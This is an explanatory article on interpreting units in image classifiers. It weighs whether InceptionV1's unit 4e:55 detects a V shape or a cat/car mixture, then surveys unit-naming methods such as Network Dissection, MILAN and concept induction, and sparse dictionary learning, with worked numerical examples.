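Flames, pool tables and trains are the strongest evidence in this list for the V account, because a unit that only mixed cats with cars should not respond to them. They also count against explanations based on other features that cats and cars share. For instance, a cat's eyes and a car's headlights are both pairs of bright spots side by side, but the corner of a pool table has no such pair. Inhibition by round shapes also fits the V account, since a unit that distinguishes pointed outlines from rounded ones would be expected to show it.

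The list has weaknesses, though. The reports leave open whether Cammarata predicted these responses or picked the images from those that already activated the unit, and the difference matters a great deal. They also give no figure for how many V shapes fail to activate the unit. The dobermann is an awkward case because its head is fairly wedge-shaped, and someone who hadn't yet seen the activation might well have called it pointed. Cat legs are also hard to fit, since a single leg doesn't form a V, although two can meet in one.

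The objection from *Zoom In* also needs an answer. If the unit detected only a V, adding whiskers and headlights to an optimised image would not increase its activation. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit does detect cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share. This claim fits the optimised images better, but it is weaker than the claim that 4e:55 is simply a V detector.

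### Recursive generalisation and superposition

Cammarata reports more than a hundred "pose neurons" like 4e:55 in InceptionV1, each of which detects one pose across cars, dogs and other objects. He finds them by asking how he would describe a unit if he couldn't list groups of nouns.

Cammarata calls the wider pattern recursive generalisation. A unit first detects one pattern and, as training continues, comes to detect related patterns, then patterns related to those. His clearest example comes from a language model, where a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead combine unrelated patterns in one unit. He attributes the rest of the apparent mixing largely to poor tools, poor explanations and networks that learned badly.

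*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* usefully reserves "polysemanticity" for what an investigator observes and treats superposition as one possible cause. A comment on the post imagines a unit that responds when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy would call the unit polysemantic, but both changes increase entropy, and the unit may respond only to that increase. Cammarata similarly writes that polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer.

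Sparse dictionaries were developed in response to superposition, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used them to split some of that network's polysemantic units into simpler features. This doesn't settle whether superposition made those units polysemantic, because a dictionary could equally well split a unit whose various responses all developed from a single pattern.

Most of the attention went to the essay's claims about language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. He also estimates that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons in the older GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, whereas his 2023 project interpreted only 1.7 per cent. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he presents the essay as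 a working hypothesis and that a technical companion paper will describe these experiments in detail.

### The replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports.

The chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" shows why the definition matters. Each step is reasonable, but the two ends have nothing visible in common. If such a chain counts as one meaning, a patient observer could connect almost any set of images, and the claim that most units have one meaning would be very hard to refute. Cammarata offers a partial defence by proposing to treat a unit with two or three meanings as one unit with grouped meanings, on the grounds that the network treats them as similar. But that similarity needs to be measured, because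 a person's ability to think of a connection doesn't show that the network uses it.

Nanda also worries about completeness, Hindustan Times reports. Researchers may understand part of what a unit does without being sure they have found everything, and the unit may play a different role in combination with others. This applies to 4e:55 even if the V account is right about every image in the table, because a handful of images can't show that the unit has no further facet.

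Other critics say less about the image classifier. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center stresses how little anyone understands of today's leading models. Both are reasonable warnings about the larger hopes attached to the essay, but neither is evidence against a V shape in 4e:55. Other readers were very enthusiastic, and one OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. thezvi calls the essay a solid contribution that is overstated in places.

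Unit 4e:55 now seems more likely to detect a shared shape than an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars, mainly because it also responds to flames, pool tables and trains. But the person who proposed this explanation chose those examples, and a controlled experiment to test it would take little work.

### Separating a shared shape from a mixture

Shape and category vary together in most photographs, so the experiment has to vary them independently, using some cats with a rounded outline and some pointed things that are neither cats nor cars. The table gives invented activations for three explanations of what the unit detects. In the third, a V shape alone produces a moderate response, and cat or car details increase it.

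| Image | Shared shape | Arbitrary mixture | Shape with offshoots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face, pointed outline | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cat face, rounded outline | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Car front, pointed outline | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Car front, rounded outline | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Other object, pointed outline | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Other object, rounded outline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effect of shape is the average difference in activation between pointed and rounded versions. It is 8 under the shared-shape account, 0 under the arbitrary-mixture account and about 5.7 under the account of a shape with offshoots. The effect of category is the average activation for cats and cars minus the average for other objects. It is 0, 8 and 2.5 under the same three accounts. The original cat and car grid contained mostly images like those in the first and third rows, where all three accounts predict the same activation. Studying that grid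 for longer could therefore suggest a new explanation but not confirm it.

Computer graphics make the images easy to produce. A designer can reshape the nose of a car model while keeping the headlights, paint and camera angle fixed, or widen a cat's jaw without changing its eyes and whiskers. For the other objects, the designer can fill the same V-shaped outline with fur, metal or a flat colour. Size, position and contrast should match across all versions, and each type should have many examples. The investigator should decide what counts as pointed before measuring any activation. Values before the ReLU are more informative than outputs because they also show whether rounded shapes inhibit the unit or just fail to excite it.

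If a unit's activation falls when photographs are turned upside down, the unit could be detecting either V shapes or cats. Turning a photograph over changes a V into a peak, but a cat detector may also respond less to an upside-down cat. The comparison is useful only if bare V shapes, with no cat or car details, are turned over as well.

Another check uses ordinary photographs. People who don't know the activations can rate how pointed the outline is in several hundred photographs of cats and, separately, several hundred of cars. If the unit detects a V, the more pointed cats should activate it more than the rounder ones, and the same should hold for cars. If the unit responds to an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars, the ratings would predict little about its activation within either group.

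The unit's weights allow a more direct test. The first 256 channels of module 4e come from 1 by 1 filters, so each neuron of channel 55 reads only the 528 channels of module 4d at a single position. The contribution of channel k is w(k)a(k), its weight times its activation, and an investigator can list all 528 contributions for a cat and for a car. With only three kinds of input, the two accounts might predict the following:

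| Input from module 4d | Cat, shared shape | Car, shared shape | Cat, mixture | Car, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted outlines | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Eyes and whiskers | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Bonnet and headlights | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The total is 8 in every column, but the cosine similarity between the cat and car columns is 0.9 for a shared shape and 0 for a mixture. A high similarity in the real network would be good but not conclusive evidence that the network treats the two as alike. Channels in module 4d may also respond to several things, and a channel that mixes cats with cars would contribute in both cases without detecting any V.

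A clear result for a mixture would not establish superposition, which also requires that the layer stores more features than it has units. A clear result for a shared shape would not establish recursive generalisation either, because that is a claim about how the unit developed. To test that claim, a researcher would have to save copies of a network during training and show each copy the same controlled images. If the unit's responses to cats and cars grew out of an earlier response to bare V shapes, the response to V shapes should appear first. If the responses to cats and cars appeared at different times, and both before the response to bare V shapes, the branching account would be wrong for that unit. A newly trained InceptionV1 may have no counterpart to 4e:55, so the researcher would probably have to follow a group of units that end up responding to more than one kind of object.

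## Naming units in a dictionary of attributes

InceptionV1 has thousands of channels, and nobody can remember a set of pictures for each. An attribute dictionary is a searchable record of what investigators have learned about each unit. An entry lists the unit, the images that activate it, a proposed attribute such as "floppy ear", a score for how well the attribute fits, and the counterexamples. A counterexample is an image that has the attribute but doesn't activate the unit, or one that activates the unit but lacks the attribute.

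### Pictures before words

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) proposed a "semantic dictionary" that uses pictures instead of words. It pairs each neuron's activation with an image optimised to activate that neuron, and sorts the pairs by the size of the activation. For one position in a photograph of a Labrador, the largest activations in a layer give a row of pictures in which a person might recognise a floppy ear, a snout or fur. Directions in activation space can be paired with images in the same way.

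The article gives good reasons not to label units with words too quickly. InceptionV1 has several detectors for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them, and a one-word label would make their entries identical. Other patterns are familiar but have no name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn patterns for which people have no concept.

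If a dictionary contains only pictures, nobody can search it for "ear" or use it to count the ear detectors in two networks. Two people may also interpret the same picture differently without noticing. A named attribute can be tested and shown to be wrong. It therefore makes sense to keep the pictures in the entry and treat the attribute as a hypothesis about them.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so the data show where in an image the cat is. The method scores a channel against 1,197 concepts as follows:

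1. Run the images through the network and record the channel's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the channel's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both active and labelled (the intersection) and the pixels that are active, labelled or both (the union). Add up each count over all images that have labels of the relevant category.
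5. Divide the total intersection by the total union to get the intersection over union, or IoU, and keep the concept with the highest score.

Suppose a channel has 400 active pixels, a concept has 600 labelled pixels, and 200 pixels are both active and labelled. The union is 400 + 600 − 200 = 800, so the IoU is 200/800 = 0.25. Half of the active pixels have the concept's label, and the channel is active on a third of the concept's pixels.

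Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if the IoU between its active pixels and the pixels labelled with that concept exceeds 0.04. With 400 active and 600 labelled pixels, an overlap of 39 is enough, since 39/961 is just under 0.041. More than 90 per cent of the active pixels then lie outside the labelled area. They found that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank against each other. The threshold is therefore suitable for comparing networks, but passing it is weak evidence for any single dictionary entry.

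IoU can also be low when the match is good. Step 2 marks only about 0.5 per cent of pixels as active, so a concept that covers a large area can't score well. If sky fills 20 per cent of all pixels, a channel that is active only on sky scores about 0.5/20 = 0.025 and fails the test. An entry should also give the share of active pixels that lie on the concept, which is 100 per cent here, and the share of the concept covered by active pixels.

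To check the labels, raters looked at 15 highlighted image patches per unit and decided whether a phrase described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. These figures cover only units for which raters had already agreed with a human label (194 of 256 in the last layer), so they leave out the units hardest to name.

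Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to name single channels. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each channel with a weighted combination of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. In that network, single channels match nameable concepts much more often than random directions do. Carefully chosen directions might match better still, which is one reason to learn a sparse dictionary.

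### Logical formulas and written descriptions

A single concept often covers only part of what a unit detects. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) therefore combined Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT. At each step, their search extends the ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the best ten. They applied it to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes.

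For unit 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, while a formula of ten concepts reached 0.17. The formula included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the unit appears to detect most kinds of sports ground. Across all units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts.

Even a score of 0.099 is a loose fit, and part of that rise is automatic, because the search can always keep the shorter formula if the longer one is worse. Anyone who uses such formulas should score them again on images not used in the search.

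Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged 69 per cent to be meaningful and 31 per cent polysemantic. Some of the meaningful units had formulas that look absurd. For example, the unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails, a pattern with no label in Broden. Someone who saw only the formula would probably have called the unit polysemantic, as people did with 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars. Some of the 31 per cent may therefore also detect a single feature that the researchers didn't notice.

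Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) replaced the fixed vocabulary with free text in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Their method, MILAN, represents a unit by the regions that most strongly activate it in its top 15 images. For each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, three people described what these regions had in common. A captioning model trained on these 60,000 descriptions can label the units of other networks.

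A captioning model tends to give safe, general answers. MILAN corrects for this by choosing the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

where p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe the set of regions E as d, p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit, and λ is 0.2. Suppose the model gives "text" a probability of 0.20 for these regions and 0.05 in general, and gives "text on screens" 0.15 and 0.0005. An ordinary captioner would choose "text". MILAN's scores are −1.01 for "text" and −0.38 for "text on screens", so it chooses the more specific description.

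Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare each method's output with human descriptions. For a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.35, plain captioning 0.27, Network Dissection 0.25 and logical formulas 0.01. The comparison penalises logical formulas because they don't read like sentences. More seriously, the people wrote their descriptions from the same top images, so a high score means that MILAN describes those images as a person would, but both could be wrong about the unit. MILAN also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as labelling brass instruments as noodle dishes, giving vague descriptions like "similar color patterns", and sometimes describing the surroundings of the highlighted region.

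An experiment with misleading text gives better evidence that the labels are useful. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on images from ten classes, with the correct class name printed in a corner of half of the images, and tested it on images with a random and usually wrong class name. Accuracy was 58.8 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent on images without text. MILAN labelled 300 of 1,024 units as responding to text, and setting 13 of these to zero raised accuracy by 4.9 points. When the researchers chose units by the same ranking but without the labels, the gain was less than one point. They had used the misleading test images to decide how many units to remove for the 4.9-point gain, which fell to 3.1 points when they did not use those images for this.

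### Concept induction

Concept induction treats naming a unit as a logic problem. An investigator collects a positive set of images that activate the unit strongly and a negative set that activate it weakly. A program then searches for a description that is true of the positive set and false of the negative set, using terms from an ontology. An ontology is a structured list of concepts in which, for example, a crosswalk belongs to a wider class of road features.

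Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, tried this on ten scene categories from the SUN2012 data set. They trained an InceptionV3 on these scenes and examined a late layer of 64 units. The positive set held images with at least 80 per cent of the unit's maximum activation, and the negative set held those with at most 20 per cent. The program scored each description by

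coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that don't fit) / (all images in both sets).

Coverage can mislead when strong activations are rare. With 10 positive and 490 negative images, an attribute that appears in none of them scores (0 + 490)/500 = 0.98. A high score therefore needs an independent check. The researchers searched Google Images for each label and confirmed the label if at least 80 per cent of the pictures they found activated the unit. They confirmed 32 of the 64 labels. For 29 of the 32, a statistical test on further pictures also showed that the label's pictures activated the unit significantly more strongly than pictures found with other labels.

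The results of this second round show why confirmation is not enough:

| Label | Pictures of the label that activate the unit | Other pictures that activate it | Significant difference in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 95% | 23% | Yes |
| Fence | 100% | 79% | Yes |
| Cars (unit 28) | 95% | 73% | No |

The fence unit passed both tests but is active for most pictures, whatever they show. If one picture in 20 shows a fence, only about 6 per cent of the pictures that activate the unit contain one. If crosswalks are equally common, the figure for the crosswalk unit is about 18 per cent. The tests support the claim that these units respond to fences and crosswalks, but whether either unit is active is a poor guide to whether its attribute is present. The strength of the activation may be a better guide.

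Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, built their vocabulary from measurable properties instead of objects. They took 20-by-20-pixel patches, mostly background, from five collections of agricultural images and measured each patch's texture, edges and the like. A program derived descriptions for selected channels at three depths of four networks from 70 per cent of the images, and the researchers tested the descriptions on the rest.

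A description had to pass a significance test and reach a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta pairs every patch that fits the description with every patch that doesn't. It is the share of pairs in which the fitting patch activates the channel more, minus the share in which it activates the channel less. The 0.33 threshold is modest, because at that value the patch that doesn't fit still produces the higher activation in about a third of pairs.

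Of 105,000 combinations of channel and type of measurement, 48,013 were tested, and 13,164 of those (27.4 per cent) passed. The average pass rate fell from 40.2 per cent in middle layers to 12.0 per cent in the deepest. One likely reason is that deep channels respond to things that measurements of texture and edges can't describe. Edge measurements had the highest pass rate, 64.5 per cent, but Dalal and colleagues tested these only in middle layers, where most types of measurement did better. They note that such an association doesn't show which properties influence the classification.

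### Testing a name on generated images

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, made the test part of the naming procedure. It has three stages:

1. Select units that respond much more strongly to some images than to most. The researchers required the 99th percentile of a unit's activations to be at least ten times its median, and collected the top 20 images for each selected unit.
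2. Crop each image to its most active region and group similar crops. For each group, CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, picks two names from a list of candidates.
3. Generate new images from each name with a text-to-image model. The name's activation rate is the share of these images that activate the unit more than 99 per cent of real photographs do.

The top images for unit 162 of a ResNet-18 suggested two names, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Because both names came from the same images, new images were needed to tell which fitted better. On these, the unit's activation rate was 26 per cent for the beards and 98 per cent for the coat.

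On ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that also chooses names with CLIP. But the procedure calculates this average after discarding every name below the initial average, which raises the figure without improving any name. For example, rates of 90, 80, 30 and 20 per cent average 55, and discarding the last two raises the average to 85. Without this verification step, the method averaged 72.9 per cent, which is fairer to compare with 57.9, though it is still higher because the method leaves out units that are hard to name.

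The test also depends on the image generator. The average rate was 75.5 per cent for a network trained on satellite photographs, compared with 84.4 per cent for one trained on ordinary scenes. The pictures generated for the satellite network looked clearly different from real aerial views. A low rate can therefore mean that the name is wrong or that the pictures are unsuitable.

A high rate shows that images with the attribute activate the unit, but not that other images leave it inactive. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in macaque monkeys, tested both activation and suppression. It used "digital twins", computer models of the neurons, and images generated from descriptions of what should activate or suppress each neuron. In the visual area V4, the activating images drove 96.1 per cent of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images.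 The suppressing images drove 97.6 per cent below the 5th percentile. Random images achieved this for only about 10 per cent of neurons. An investigator could likewise test a classifier unit with generated images that narrowly lack the attribute, such as straight dense coats for a unit named "curly dense coat".

### Attributes missing from the vocabulary

A method that chooses from a fixed list returns the best match on the list, even if the right concept is missing. In the study by Bau and colleagues, human annotators described one unit as a window detector, while the program labelled it "chequered". The annotators labelled another unit "horizontal lines", and the program labelled it "crosswalk". The human label isn't necessarily the better one. Testing the first unit on images of single-pane windows and of chequered cloth would show which of the two attributes activates it.

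To find a missing attribute, an investigator can collect images that activate the unit strongly but don't fit its label, and ask people who haven't seen the label what the images share. If they agree, the investigator adds the attribute to the vocabulary, labels a new set of images and scores the unit again. If they find nothing in common, the investigator should record that in the entry. Newer methods search for labels more flexibly. *LINE* (2026), for example, uses a large language model to label units over repeated rounds without extra training. But trying many labels on the same images makes a chance fit more likely, so the final test should use new images.

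### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

Most of these methods label a unit using only a small part of its activation range. Network Dissection uses the top 0.5 per cent of activations, MILAN uses 15 images and Ji and colleagues use 20. Concept induction includes weak activations but leaves out everything between 20 and 80 per cent of the maximum. A label that fits the top images may therefore not fit images that activate the unit moderately.

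The check measures how often the same label fits images at each level of activation. If "floppy ear" fits 80 of 100 images chosen at random from the top 0.5 per cent by activation, but only 30 of 100 from the top 5 per cent, the entry should read "floppy ear at high activation" and list what the other 70 images show. Contrastive examples can also help in choosing the label. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses them alongside the activating images to label channels of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. This should discourage labels that fit both groups equally well, such as "animal" for a unit that is active for some animals but not others.

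### Attributes that occur together

One unit in the SUN2012 study has the label "pillow, ceiling_fan". Pillows and ceiling fans are both common in bedrooms, so the unit may respond to either, both, or something else in the room. Six other units have the label "snowy_mountain", which is also one of the ten classes. Each could respond to snow, peaks, sky or the whole scene, and the dictionary doesn't show which.

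Suppose 90 photographs in a collection show a bed with a pillow, 5 show only a bed and 5 show only a pillow. Counting whole images, a unit that is active for exactly the photographs with pillows gets an IoU of 1 for "pillow" and 90/100 = 0.9 for "bed". Only ten photographs distinguish the two labels, so a few labelling errors could reverse their order. Pixel labels help with beds and pillows because they mostly occupy different pixels, but they don't help with attributes that share the same pixels, such as "fur" and "brown".

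Captions make it harder to tell which attribute a channel detects. *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization* (Guo, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) describes a dictionary for bird classifiers that gives each channel a probability for every attribute instead of a single label. When an image activates a channel, every attribute in the caption gets the same credit, whether it concerns the head or the wings. The researchers rely on many images to identify the right attribute, which works only if the other attributes vary. If every bird with a red crown in the collection also has a white breast, the channel's activations can't show which of the two it detects.

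Guo and colleagues also describe how one entry can clarify another. One channel may respond to both blue and black heads, while a second responds only to blue ones. If both channels are active, the head is probably blue, and if only the first is active, it is probably black. This helps interpret a particular image, but only if the second channel's entry is correct.

As with dogs and fur, testing the unit on images that contain only one of the two attributes, such as bare beds and pillows on sofas, can show which one it detects. A person should inspect generated images before using them, because a text-to-image model prompted for a pillow may well add a bed. If the unit responds only when both are present, the right label is "pillow on a bed". If no suitable images can be found or made, the entry should list both attributes and state that nobody has separated them.

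## Learning a sparse dictionary of directions

Dictionary learning searches for directions that might match nameable concepts better than single channels do. It looks for a set of directions that can rebuild a whole layer's activations, using only a few for each activation vector. This set is called a sparse dictionary, and each direction in it is an entry.

The reasoning behind a sparse dictionary is that if a layer adds together a few features from a long list for each image, the shortest description of its activations should use those same features. Nobody has to choose the attributes beforehand. But the dictionary's entries start without names, so interpreting one takes the same pictures, labels and counterexamples as interpreting a unit.

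### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let h be the list of channel activations at one position. A sparse autoencoder with m entries computes a coefficient for each entry and then uses the coefficients to rebuild h:

z = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

The first line is the encoder. W has one row of weights per entry, and b is a list of biases. The second line is the decoder, where dᵢ is the direction of entry i and c is a constant vector. The coefficient zᵢ serves as the entry's activation. Training leaves the classifier alone and adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

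‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|),

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which pushes most coefficients to zero.

Doubling the length of dᵢ and halving zᵢ halves the penalty on zᵢ without changing the reconstruction. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* prevents this by multiplying each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its direction. The penalty also makes coefficients too small. If h is exactly one entry of length 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.95 instead of 1. Some newer versions avoid this by keeping only the k largest coefficients, with no penalty on their size.

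### Three attributes in two channels

Two channels can hold three attributes if the directions are spread evenly around a circle:

a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (−0.5, 0.866), a3 = (−0.5, −0.866).

Each has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. A ReLU never outputs negative numbers, so these must be values from before the ReLU, or values from which the average activation has been subtracted. Suppose that training has found exactly these directions, and that the encoder takes the dot product of h with each of them and applies a ReLU:

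| Attributes present | h | Dot products | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a2 | (−0.5, 0.866) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| a3 | (−0.5, −0.866) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| a1 and a2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one attribute is present, the ReLU removes the interference of −0.5 and the coefficients are exactly right. An investigator who instead made one optimised image per channel would never see a3, because channel 1 is highest for a1 and channel 2 is highest for a2.

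When a1 and a2 are both present, each lowers the other's dot product by 0.5, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.433), half of the true vector. The encoder causes this error. The dictionary is sufficient, because a1 and a2 with coefficients of 1 would rebuild h exactly, and a slower search for the best non-negative coefficients would find them. No method can tell what is present in the last row, because the layer holds the same values as when nothing is present.

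The interference matters more when attributes occur together more often. If three attributes are each present independently at 1 per cent of positions, then where one is present, at least one of the other two is also present about 2 per cent of the time. This rises to 51 per cent if each is present at 30 per cent of positions.

### Dictionary size, unused entries and reconstruction error

The investigator has to choose the number of entries and the penalty, and both affect the result. Park and colleagues varied them for a 512-channel layer of their network for images of neurons:

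| Entries | λ | Entries in use | Average number active at once | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 800 | 1,021 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2,048 | 800 | 2,035 | 4.2 | 53% |
| 4,096 | 800 | 3,970 | 7.6 | 40% |
| 8,192 | 800 | 3,733 | 9.8 | 30% |
| 4,096 | 200 | 3,850 | 13.2 | 24% |
| 4,096 | 3,200 | 3,866 | 2.9 | 72% |

Increasing the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 entries reduced the number in use, leaving more than half of the larger dictionary unused. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, an entry goes unused when its encoder output is negative for every training vector, because the ReLU then outputs zero and passes back no gradient that could bring the entry back into use. Unused entries do little harm, but they make the size of a dictionary a poor estimate of how many features a layer has.

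Park and colleagues made their interpretable pictures with a penalty of 3,200. In the table, the dictionary with that penalty leaves 72 per cent of the layer's variance unexplained. A linear classifier trained on its coefficients still reached 88.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.3 per cent for one trained on the network's own activations, so most of the missing variance is not needed to tell the four classes of neuron apart. But the dictionary's entries account for only 28 per cent of the variance, so naming them leaves most of the layer's variation undescribed.

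A low reconstruction error can be just as misleading. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a dictionary of 8,192 entries that explained 99.78 per cent of the variance in a layer of 768 channels. A dictionary with two entries per channel, one for values above the channel's average and one for values below it, would explain even more with only 1,536 entries, but it would reveal nothing new about the layer. Interpreting the error therefore requires knowing how many entries are active at once, which Sharma does not report.

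### Non-negative matrix factorisation

An older way of learning a dictionary does without an encoder. Non-negative matrix factorisation stacks n activation vectors as the rows of a matrix A and looks for matrices Z and D, with no negative numbers in either, that minimise

‖A − Z Dᵀ‖.

Each column of D is a direction, and each row of Z holds the coefficients for one activation vector. Requiring the entries to be non-negative tends to produce many zeros, even without an explicit sparsity penalty, because entries can only add to one another. Finding the coefficients for a new image requires solving a small optimisation problem, whereas an autoencoder computes them in a single pass.

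Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, prefer factorisation because it is more stable than a sparse autoencoder, whose results depend heavily on its settings. Their second reason is that factorisation is consistent with activations after a ReLU never being negative, while an autoencoder can learn directions that could not occur in the layer. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because a dictionary entry is only one term in a sum and can subtract from other terms without making the total negative.

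If factorisation is given as many dictionary entries as the layer has channels, the channels themselves can serve as the dictionary and reconstruct the activations exactly. Factorisation is therefore better suited to summarising a layer in a few directions than to finding more features than the layer has channels.

### One dictionary for all positions

A convolutional layer produces one activation vector at each position, and the usual approach treats each vector as a separate training example. The layer in Sharma's network has a 7 by 7 grid, so every photograph supplies 49 vectors. All positions share one dictionary, just as they share filters. Running the encoder at every position of a new image produces an activation map for each dictionary entry. An investigator can compare this map with labelled pixels, as they would a channel's map.

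Many positions in a photograph show only background and activate the layer weakly. For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton therefore sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image, with probability proportional to the activation's size. This saves computation but gives weak activations less influence on the dictionary.

Gorton first trained on the outputs of only one branch (one filter size) in each module, assuming that a feature would stay within the branch that suited it best. When she trained on all of module 3b, even the dictionary entry most concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. A dictionary trained on a single branch therefore contains fragments of some features.

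Another option is to average over positions first. *SALVE* trains its autoencoder on the 512 averaged channels at the end of ResNet-18. If the encoder has a ReLU, averaging first can remove the response to a small object. Suppose an entry's values before the ReLU are 3, −1, −1 and −1 at four positions. Their average is 0, so an encoder applied to the averaged channels outputs 0. An encoder applied at each position outputs 3, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.75. The encoder in *SALVE* has no ReLU, so averaging before or after encoding gives the same result, but its coefficients can be negative and are seldom exactly zero.

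### Maximising a dictionary entry

To visualise a dictionary entry, the optimiser maximises the entry's coefficient zᵢ instead of a channel's activation. The gradient passes from the coefficient through the encoder to the channels, then through the classifier to the pixels. The parameterisation, penalties and random transformations are the same as before. In *SALVE*, the image for one entry starts as noise, then shows round shapes, and then objects with the texture of a golf ball.

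As with a neuron, the optimiser should use an entry's value before any final ReLU. If coefficients can be negative, as in *SALVE*, a strongly negative value may characterise a class, and the informative image is then the one that minimises the coefficient. If the encoder takes averaged channels as input, repeating a motif across the image can raise the coefficient, for the same reason that it can raise a class logit.

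Each entry also has an encoder row, which computes its coefficient zᵢ, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it adds to the reconstruction. These are the same in the three-attribute example but can differ after training, since the encoder must also cancel interference from other entries. Maximising zᵢ shows what activates the entry, while maximising h · dᵢ shows what the entry's contribution looks like. Anyone publishing such a picture should note which quantity they maximised.

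Gorton had already made such pictures for InceptionV1 in 2024, and found that the copy of the network in Lucent, a widely available library, handled one normalisation step slightly differently from the original. This changed the network's behaviour significantly, so anyone comparing entries with published descriptions of InceptionV1's units should first check that both copies of the network give the same activations.

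### Whether people find the entries clearer

Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people for three online experiments to test this. They took 80 channels each from ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each channel, they collected the 300 ImageNet photographs that activated it most, factorised the layer's activations for these photographs into ten entries, and kept the entry that was most often the strongest.

In each trial, a participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated the channel or the entry and nine contrasting ones. The participant then decided which of two other photographs belonged with the first group, so guessing would be right half the time. In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed by noticing, for example, that only the contrasting photographs showed monkeys. The second and third experiments therefore took the contrasting photographs from the same or related ImageNet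 categories.

| Experiment | Correct for channels | Correct for entries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, related categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, related categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. In the second experiment, using entries reduced errors by more than a third. Entries from deeper layers were easier to recognise than those from early layers, while channels showed no clear trend across layers. The researchers examined the trials themselves and concluded that matching the categories had only partly worked.

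The experiment's design favours dictionary entries over channels. When a channel responds to cats and cars, participants have to make sense of both. The dictionary sorts the channel's photographs into ten groups, and the experiment uses only the entry that dominates most often. The photographs for that entry would look more uniform even if it were only a cluster of similar images. Factorisation finds groups in almost any collection of vectors, so an entry may describe the chosen images more than the network.

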